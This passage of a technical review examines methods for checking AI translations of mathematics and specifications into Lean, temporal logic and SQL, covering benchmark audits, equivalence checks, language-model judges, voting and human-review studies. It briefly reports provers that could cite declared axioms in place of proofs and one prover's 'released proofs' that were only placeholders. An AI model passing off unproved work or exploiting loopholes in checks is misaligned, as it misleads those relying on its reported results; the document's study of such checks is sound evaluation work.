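The same test flagged 76 of the statements from Zhang and colleagues' study. Reviewers had labeled 41 of these correct, but experts found defects in all 41, mostly in the English. One English statement is about the Taylor polynomial Tₘ of a suitable function f, which consists of the terms of the function's power series up to degree m. According to the statement, every such f has a constant C for which |1 − Tₘ(z)/f(0)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹ for every m and every z in the unit disk. If f is the exponential function and m is 1, the inequality becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which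 fails for nonzero z close to 0. The Lean version was a faithful translation of this false claim, and the numerical test was the only method in the study that flagged it.

None of these tests can detect a translation that is true but differs in meaning from the source. For example, the version of the theorem about maxima that has "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order passes all of them.

### An audit of 13 benchmark variants

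Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 released variants of five Lean collections. According to the abstract, they got 4,833 findings, and a program could certify the fault in 398 of them.

| Collection | Variants | Statements | Findings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
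| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

These figures are not error rates. The seven variants of miniF2F contain mostly the same problems, and two of them contain exactly the same Lean statements, so one fault can count several times. One statement can also trigger several warnings. Most of the findings are warnings about division, subtraction or functions such as square roots, and many of these warnings are harmless.

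Even the 398 certified faults include many that are not mistranslations. Half of them, all in ProverBench, are cases where a file declares an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. This is a serious problem in a benchmark because a prover can cite the axiom instead of proving anything. But the axiom may be true, as in the paper's example that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1.

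However, the checkers miss most false statements. They certified 5 faults in the original ProofNet, where *Ground False* counted 104 false statements. They also certified 8 faults in each of the two versions of miniF2F that Ospanov and colleagues had corrected by hand.

To reduce false alarms, the team had language models review the warnings. On 55 warnings the researchers had labeled themselves, GPT-5.2 dismissed 10 of the 13 false alarms but also 7 of the 42 real problems. A filter like this saves some reading but loses one real problem in six.

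All 20 statements that the team corrected and retested with provers had originally been impossible to prove. The experiment therefore shows how false statements lower scores, but not how vacuous ones raise them.

ProofGate, by Yang and colleagues, combines a search for counterexamples with three other checks: which axioms a proof uses, whether it uses forbidden commands, and how similar the Lean statement is to the English. All 635 published proofs from two provers passed the check on axioms, but 11 failed under a stricter rule because they relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Yang and colleagues also found that the "released proofs" of a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the benchmark's statements with placeholders in place of proofs.

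### Comparison with a reference translation

Comparing a translation with a correct reference translation can catch statements that are true but mistranslate the original. A prover can test whether each statement follows from the other, but any two theorems provable from Mathlib will pass. For example, the correct theorem about maxima implies the version with the swapped phrases, but should not follow from it. Mathlib already contains the correct theorem, so a prover can cite it without using the swapped version.

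Poiroux and colleagues therefore limited the allowed steps in their equivalence check, BEq+. To derive statement B from statement A, it tries three strategies:

1. It looks for a one-step proof of B that uses A.
2. It matches A's conclusion to B's, then tries to show that A's assumptions follow from B's, using a few standard commands for logic and algebra.
3. It establishes A's conclusion as an intermediate fact, then tries to reach B from there with similar commands.

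BEq+ accepts a translation only if it can derive a reference formalization from the translation and the translation from the reference. It uses no language model and runs on an ordinary processor.

The team tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, where people had labeled 1,142 of the 3,752 translations as faithful. BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the faithful ones, and according to *SemantEq*, 98.0% of the translations it accepted were faithful. This is about 550 correct acceptances and 11 wrong ones. An acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but a rejection is only weak evidence of an error, since BEq+ rejects about half of the faithful translations.

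BEq+ underestimates accuracy, but this matters less when comparing translators. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that BEq+ correlates strongly with human judgment. A translator that is right 60% of the time would score about 29%, and a better one would usually score higher. The ranking could still be wrong if one translator often phrases its statements in ways that BEq+ can't match.

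*SemantEq* shows two gaps in the limits BEq+ sets. Some of the allowed commands can still prove a statement from the library alone, and a proof can mention the other statement without needing it. The paper's own check allows only four kinds of step: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library, changing variables, and dropping or weakening part of a statement. It then tests whether the finished proof needs the other statement.

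These are the results on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif:

| Check | Labels | Accepted pairs that are equivalent | Equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | Original | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| SemantEq | Original | 100% | 51.4% |
| BEq+ | Revised | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq | Revised | 100% | 65.6% |

The revised labels make both checks look better than they are. The SemantEq team relabeled 102 pairs, 88 of which it had reviewed because its own tools had not accepted them. Removing pairs that a tool missed can only raise the share it finds. The original labels avoid this problem, and under them SemantEq leads only slightly.

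An experiment with a stronger prover is more convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to prove each statement from the other for 104 pairs that were not equivalent. It succeeded in both directions for 43 pairs with one of the four prompts and for 45 with another. Better provers therefore make the simple equivalence test less reliable. After SemantEq inspected the proofs, none of the 104 pairs passed, while up to 81.1% of 407 equivalent pairs did.

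No equivalence check can correct a wrong reference, and the same holds for Planetarium's comparison of PDDL files and SpotIt's comparison of SQL queries.

### Back-translation

Without a reference translation, a test has to compare the formal text with the original wording. Back-translation usually does this with two language models. One translates the formal text into English, and the other compares that English with the original wording.

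The first model must not see the source. It should not see comments in the code either, because they often describe what the translator meant to write. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a version of the test that removes comments. Meek and colleagues also used models from different families for the two steps, so that the judge would be less likely to miss the same errors as the first model.

Wang and colleagues warn that back-translation can make an incorrect formal statement look consistent with the source. For example, `1 / x ≠ 0` naturally translates back as "the reciprocal of x is not zero", which matches the textbook sentence word for word, but the Lean statement is false at x = 0 because Lean defines 1 / 0 as 0. If the formal statement is a flawed version of a famous theorem, the model may also write out the standard theorem instead of translating the statement it was given.

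### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads the source and the formal text together. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six kinds of error in each, for a total of 552 yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors (recall), and 24% of its "yes" answers were right (precision).

About three of every four flags were false alarms. From the published accuracy of 54.6%, we can estimate that there were roughly 84 real errors and that the model raised about 320 flags, of which 77 were right and 243 wrong. A reviewer who followed up every flag would check 58% of all the questions and still miss about 7 errors.

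The reviewer's task may be somewhat easier than this suggests. The 92 problems contained about 84 errors, so most were probably faulty. Many false alarms must then have been flags for the wrong kind of error in a statement that contained a different one. However, the researchers chose these problems because someone had already labeled them. In an ordinary collection with fewer errors, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

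The judge's success also depended on the kind of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when the translation used the wrong definition or left out a condition, and worst when the statement was complete but expressed the wrong thing.

Newer judges are much better. *Beyond LLM Judge* tested several on ProofNet, using the labels from *Ground False*. The last row combines a judge, back-translation and the numerical and vacuity tests. The counts follow from the published rates:

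| Method | Unfaithful statements caught (of 204) | Faithful statements flagged (of 163) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 160 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, 16 statements at a time | 166 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, one statement at a time | 178 | 13 |
| All tests combined | 190 | 24 |

GPT-5.5 caught 87% of the unfaithful statements, and 93% of the statements it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Part of the improvement over GPT-5.2 comes from an easier task, since GPT-5.5 only had to give one overall verdict and more than half of the statements were unfaithful. The labels may also inflate GPT-5.5's scores, because *Ground False* used a language-model judge to help produce them. A human audit without that help might have found errors that both GPT-5.5 and the other judge miss.

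False alarms become a bigger problem as translators improve. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful and the judge performs as GPT-5.5 did here. It would catch about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag 76 of the other 950, so 63% of its flags would be false alarms. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found so few real mistakes among the rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

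Judges also differ in strictness. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the more lenient judge accepted nearly every translation that the stricter one accepted. Requiring both to accept a translation is therefore little different from using the stricter judge alone. A Lean expert gave exactly the same score as the judges to 115 of 138 translations that both had accepted. The expert didn't score rejected translations, so this comparison doesn't show how many good ones the judges rejected.

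*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, wrongly flagged statements that were logically equivalent to the source, such as "not A and not B" for "neither A nor B". The judge also missed six subtle errors, including some where the translation had replaced one property with another.

### Testing a statement's consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a test that replaces the judge's overall verdict with many small proofs. It works as follows:

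1. A language model reads the English theorem and writes "probes", which are statements that should or should not follow from it. To target common errors, a program also makes an altered copy of the theorem, for example by dropping an assumption, and the model looks for probes that distinguish the copy from the original.
2. A model translates the probes into Lean.
3. A prover has up to 30 seconds to work out how each probe relates to the candidate translation.
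4. The score is the weighted share of probes that behave as predicted. A candidate passes at 0.93 or above, goes to a human reviewer between 0.78 and 0.93, and fails below that.

One theorem says that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The candidate translation omitted "closed". A probe about 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) exposed the error, because the candidate implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous there, which is false.

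On a benchmark of deliberately altered theorems, the method found 89.6% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. At the same false-alarm rate, a language-model judge found 63.3% and back-translation found 58.9%. On 384 real machine translations, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's agreement with experts was 0.58, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

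Mohammad and Sheikh also prove a guarantee. If each probe has a chance of at least α of exposing an error, the probability that k independent probes all miss it is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^k \leq e^{-\alpha k}.$$

The estimated α is 0.31 for wrong types, the hardest kind of error in the study, so fifteen probes would miss fewer than 1% of them.

The guarantee assumes that the prover can settle every probe. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that the prover fails on about 7% of the probes it should be able to prove, and their correction subtracts 0.07 from the guaranteed probability for each probe. With their usual 32 probes, the correction subtracts 2.24 from a probability that can't exceed 1, so no guarantee remains.

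A more basic problem is that α is zero whenever the library can prove both the intended theorem and the wrong translation. Assuming a statement that is already provable doesn't make any new probes provable, so every probe gives the same result for both. In principle, the test therefore cannot distinguish the theorem about maxima from the version with the swapped phrases, which is Mohammad and Sheikh's main example.

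Their good results on swapped phrases need another explanation. Many of the altered theorems may have been false, and the test can detect false theorems. Or the prover may have run out of time on probes it could have proved without the candidate, and its failures then looked like signs of an error. If so, a stronger prover would make the test worse, as with the simple equivalence check.

### Revising a translation until it passes

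Many systems return test failures to the translator and repeat the process until the translation passes every test. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studies how imperfect tests affect this loop.

An extra test can backfire. If it rejects a correct translation, the loop continues, and a later, incorrect version may pass. Suppose that the loop currently returns a correct translation for a share c of problems and an incorrect one that passes every test for a share w. A new test rejects a share f of those correct translations and misses a share m of the incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the new share of incorrect translations, w′, satisfies

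$$m\,w \;\leq\; w' \;\leq\; w + f\,c.$$

The incorrect translations that the new test misses still get through, which gives the lower limit. New failures can come only from problems where the test rejects a correct translation, which gives the upper limit. If w is 10%, c is 70%, m is 40% and f is 5%, the new share lies between 4% and 13.5%. If the test never rejects a correct translation, it can't increase the share.

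The result assumes that the translator produces the same versions in the same order regardless of the test results. Real translators revise in response to those results, so the limits may not hold for them. Xu and colleagues prove a second result without this assumption: a correct first draft can end up incorrect only if some test wrongly rejects it. On ProofNet, tests rejected correct first drafts for 16% of the problems checked by hand, but none of these ended up incorrect. On a set of everyday reasoning problems, the figure was 24%, and revision made 8% of all the translations incorrect and corrected 16%.

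The judges in this study were unreliable on harder mathematics. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, missed 9.8% of the errors on miniF2F but 73.3% on ProofNet. It still helped, since removing it raised the share of ProofNet problems with an incorrect translation that passed from 9.0% to 15.2%. However, the study used another model to measure these shares, and that model missed 72.1% of the errors on ProofNet. It rated about 76% of the final ProofNet translations as faithful, while people accepted only 60% of their sample, so the real shares are probably much higher.

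A second test, which checked whether every claim in the source appeared in the translation, also missed 92% of the unfaithful translations that the main judge had missed. The same model ran both tests, so asking it a different question caught few additional errors.

### Agreement among independent translations

The last approach is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 translations of each ProofNet problem, discarded those that didn't compile and used the similarities among the rest to choose one. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 45.1%. A correct translation was often among the candidates even when the method chose an incorrect one.

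Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an agreement-based system that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. The system extracts rules and variables from a document such as an HR handbook and translates them into formal logic, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. It builds on research by Bayless and colleagues, whose method, according to *VERAFI* (2025), stores each formal rule with a plain-language version.

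When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into logic, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*. DevPath's course *automated reasoning checks* adds that the models work independently and that their level of agreement determines a confidence score. The company can set a minimum score. A solver then works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on further facts.

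AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and again promises up to 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). This is a best case for recognizing correct answers. It doesn't measure how often a wrong answer passes or how often the models mistranslate.

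Agreement between the models also checks only part of the translation. If the system mistranslates a rule when it first processes the handbook, the solver will apply the wrong rule even if all the models translate a later question perfectly. AWS therefore recommends testing the rules separately.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses disagreement between models to improve a translation. Several models translate a requirement into a logic for sequences of events, which can express rules such as "every request eventually gets a response". A program finds where the formulas differ in meaning and uses those differences to guide the models toward a single version. Accuracy reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets, after the researchers had removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Real users' requirements would not be filtered this way. When the researchers tried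 the method on laws, the main difficulty was the vocabulary of basic facts from which the formulas are built.

Voting works well when models make different mistakes. If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in at most 6% of cases. When all five agree, they are almost never wrong.

Now suppose that each model is still right 80% of the time, but half of its errors come from wording that misleads every model in the same way. All five then agree on a wrong translation in 10% of cases and on a correct one in about 50%, so about one unanimous result in six is wrong. Adding more models increases this share. With ten, more than a quarter of the unanimous results are wrong, because independent errors prevent many of the correct agreements but none of the shared wrong ones.

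Using models from different companies can reduce errors that come from similar training, but it doesn't help when the source is misleading or incomplete. If ten models had translated Erdős problem 124 from the website, all ten could have produced the same easier problem, because the English text left out some conditions.

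## Whether people can find the errors by reading or by answering questions

When every model makes the same mistake, the person who made the request may be the only one who can catch it. One argument for formal translation is that this person can check the result by reading it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked for evidence in 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as easy for people to interpret. None had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

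Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what must happen over time, such as "the door stays locked until the alarm is off". Engineers use it to specify how robots and other machines should behave. Its formulas are often only a line long, so they should be easier to check than a complicated SQL query or a Lean statement that depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

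Linear temporal logic, one of the simplest versions, treats time as a series of steps. It adds four main symbols to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x holds now and at every later step |
| F(x) | x holds now or at some later step |
| X(x) | x holds at the next step |
| x U y | y holds at some point, and x holds at every step until then |

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining this logic in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They asked people to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The students had all taken lectures on the logic, and most of the researchers worked in formal verification. These are the shares of wrong answers:

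| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year | 24% | 47% |

People made about half as many mistakes when reading as when writing, which supports letting a model write the specification and a person check it. But the researchers who were tested still misread about one formula in seven. At that rate, a researcher checking a specification with ten such formulas would misread at least one about 80% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. The real figure is probably lower, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round.

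Some mistakes came from everyday English. About half of the 57 students thought "x until y" allows y never to happen, although the formula requires y to happen. Other readers added an "always" that wasn't there. For example, R → X(X(X(R))) means that if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now, but several people read it as a rule for every step, which would require a G in front.

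When writing formulas, people most often made the opposite mistake and left out G, the "always" operator. A reader who automatically adds "always" is therefore likely to miss this error.

Another formula requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula.

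### Approving specifications that fail

To check a formula, a reader has to understand it and work out what it allows. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with rules for the blue team written in signal temporal logic, which adds exact times and numerical values to temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether some of those plans would lose or no plan could follow the rules.

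Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reader who did this with the faulty parcel file would approve it, because it allows the correct seven-step plan as well as the one that overloads the truck.

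Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with the score (0.28). People who had this familiarity were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research in which years of practice predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did.

For some of the situations, participants saw the rules written in English, with one condition per line. They tended to prefer this version to the formulas, but it did not significantly improve their answers, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. People who check the same type of system every day might do better, because the game was new to everyone and experts in formal methods don't necessarily practice this kind of checking.

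### Repairing database queries

SQL looks more like English than temporal logic does, and its users can see a query's result as well as the query itself. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave 26 people wrong queries that models had written for questions in Spider. Nine participants were SQL novices, ten were intermediate users and seven were experienced. They repaired 56% of the queries on average, but only 30% of the hard ones.

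Every query in the study was wrong and participants had to fix it, so the study doesn't measure how often people notice an error when they have no reason to suspect one. The 56% may overestimate that rate, but it may also underestimate it, since someone can spot a mistake without knowing enough SQL to repair it.

Ning and colleagues also tested three kinds of help:

| Help | Queries repaired |
|---|---|
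| None | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation in English | 56% |
| Diagram of the query | 60% |
| Chatbot | 53% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. However, when participants ignored the help, the researchers counted the query as repaired without help. Experienced users ignored the explanations for about half of the queries that had them, while novices ignored them for only 14%. Experienced users are therefore overrepresented in the "None" row, which could hide a real benefit for novices. Most participants felt that the explanations helped them find mistakes, but half thought the explanations were no use for fixing them.

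Ning and colleagues conclude that people handle self-contained mistakes, such as a wrong value in a filter, better than mistakes that involve several database tables. That is plausible, but their figures don't establish it, because the paper gives the success rate for wrong values as 61% in one table and 33% in another.

### Formalizing proofs with AI

In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven Lean users six problems each, with written proofs. Each user translated three without AI and three with any AI tools they liked. Access to AI raised the chance of getting both the statement and the proof right by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50).

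The participant who relied most on AI had little experience with Lean or mathematics and got only one of the six problems right. Most of the others wrote much of the Lean themselves and regularly rejected the AI's suggestions, which requires enough knowledge to recognize a bad one. One participant's result can't establish a pattern, and the tools date from mid-2025.

Although the study measured writing rather than reading, one answer shows what a reader has to look for. The problem was to find all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), meaning all whole numbers x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. One participant correctly stated and proved in Lean that every solution has this form, but left out the converse, that every number of this form is a solution. An experienced Lean user who graded the work noticed the omission. However,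 the audits of ProofNet showed that even experts often disagree about which Lean statements are faithful.

### Asking about a case instead

A person who can't read a specification may still know what should happen in a particular situation. A program can therefore produce several translations, find a case where their outcomes differ, and ask the person which outcome they want.

Suppose that someone tells a home assistant, "Keep the porch light on until someone comes home." A model might produce three versions:

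- **A:** The light stays on until someone comes home, and someone must come home. This is what U means in linear temporal logic.
- **B:** The light stays on until someone comes home, or forever if nobody does.
- **C:** Someone must come home, and the light must go off at that moment.

The program can then compare them on a few possible evenings:

| Evening | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone comes home at nine and the light goes off | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
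| Someone comes home at nine and the light stays on until ten | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Nobody comes home and the light stays on all night | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

A useful question is "If nobody comes home, should the light stay on all night?", because a yes rules out every version except B. Asking about the evening when the light goes off at nine would not help, because all three versions allow it.

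But B doesn't require the light to go off after someone arrives. If the person wants that too, none of the three versions is right. A question about the light staying on until ten would reveal this, because a no would rule out B as well. A program that stops as soon as one version remains would never ask that question.

The same approach works for SQL. SpotIt already searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. A manager who doesn't know what a join is could look at a database in which Ana has two projects and Ben has one, and then choose whether the average salary should be 53,333 or 60,000.

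### How much the questions help

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built TiCoder, which applies this idea to requests for computer programs. A language model writes several programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores each test as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(p, f)}{\max(p, f)},$$

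where p is the number of programs that pass and f is the number that fail. The score is highest when half of the programs pass, because either answer from the user then eliminates half of them.

In an experiment, 15 programmers looked for the one correct program among five suggestions. Each person did three tasks, using a different method for each:

| Method | Correct on average |
|---|---|
| Read the five programs | 40% |
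| First judge whether two proposed tests are right | 84% |
| First supply the outputs for two tests | 64% |

Judging the tests made a large and statistically significant difference, but supplying the outputs did not make a significant one. People who judged the tests correctly still had three or four programs to choose from, so elimination alone would have raised the chance of a blind guess being right from 20% to at most 33%. The tests must have helped in other ways too, perhaps by giving people concrete examples to think about. The study had only 15 participants, and nine of them came from universities, although *Intent Formalization* describes the participants as professional developers.

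One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with this answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if they had seen it in a test. After a wrong answer, TiCoder permanently removes the correct program from its list of candidates, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

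Users may not need to answer many questions. According to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one benchmark and 1.5 on another to propose a test that matched the intended behavior. In a later paper's simulations with four models, answering up to five questions raised the accuracy of the top suggestion by an average of about 46 percentage points. But the simulated user took every answer from a correct program, so it never made a mistake.

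*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) shows users which part of a temporal-logic formula comes from each phrase of a sentence, and lets them correct the translation by editing these pairs. Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. The system translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after up to three rounds of editing. The researchers made the edits themselves and compared the results with the experts' formulas, so the improvement shows what a specialist who knows the right answer can do.

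One of the sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b must hold now or at the next step, but the model's translation required b to hold exactly two steps later. A third reading is that b must hold at both of the next two steps. Asking about one case, where b holds only at the next step, would identify the expert's reading.

Even the experts' formulas weren't always right. One of the five sentences that the system never got right begins "*a* must always hold" and then allows two steps for recovery. The expert's formula requires only that *a* hold twice in a row at some point, so it is satisfied even if *a* holds for the first two steps and never again.

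*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that detects when it should ask the user a question. It first checks for missing details, such as a time limit, and then for phrases with more than one meaning. For ambiguous phrases, it writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and asks about the differences. Users may need this prompting, since three computer science students with basic training judged correctly whether a requirement was ambiguous only about 72% of the time.

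When users answered its questions, ClarifySTL correctly translated 91.5% to 98.4% of the unclear requirements, depending on the benchmark and the type of problem. General-purpose models that asked their own questions reached 58% to 82%. All ten people who answered the questions had at least three years of experience with signal temporal logic, so the results may not apply to ordinary users.

Fang and colleagues also conclude that systems that ask questions do better than those that don't, but their results are mixed. They tested five general-purpose models with and without questions and measured how often the models' formulas agreed with the reference on sample signals. Asking questions raised all five models' scores by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points on one benchmark but lowered them by 1.8 to 3.6 points on the other. Perhaps the models asked unnecessary questions and then rewrote requirements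 that had been clear. ClarifySTL scored 11 to 12 points higher than the best system without questions on both benchmarks, so the quality of the questions probably matters a lot.

### Errors that the questions miss

Suppose the person with the porch light wants it on every evening, but all three versions apply only to tonight. All three then give the same result for tomorrow, so the program doesn't ask about it. TiCoder's score has the same limitation, because a test that every program passes or every program fails scores 0, even if it would expose a mistake they all share. Generating more versions helps only if one of them avoids the mistake, and as with voting, models often misread the same wording in the same way.

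Questions about cases are also less useful for theorems, because they can expose a false statement but not a true one that is weaker than the source, such as the theorem about maxima with "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order.

Finally, a system can ask the right questions and still mistranslate the answers. In the main example from Fang and colleagues, the user explains that a signal x₂ should "decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds, starting when another signal, x₁, first exceeds 0.2. ClarifySTL adds both details to the English requirement and produces this formula:

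$$F_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5)$$

The numbers in brackets are times in seconds. The formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 for the first 30 seconds of the run if x₁ exceeds 0.2 at any time between seconds 10 and 150. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula places no limit on x₂ from then on, although the user had just explained when the 30 seconds should start.
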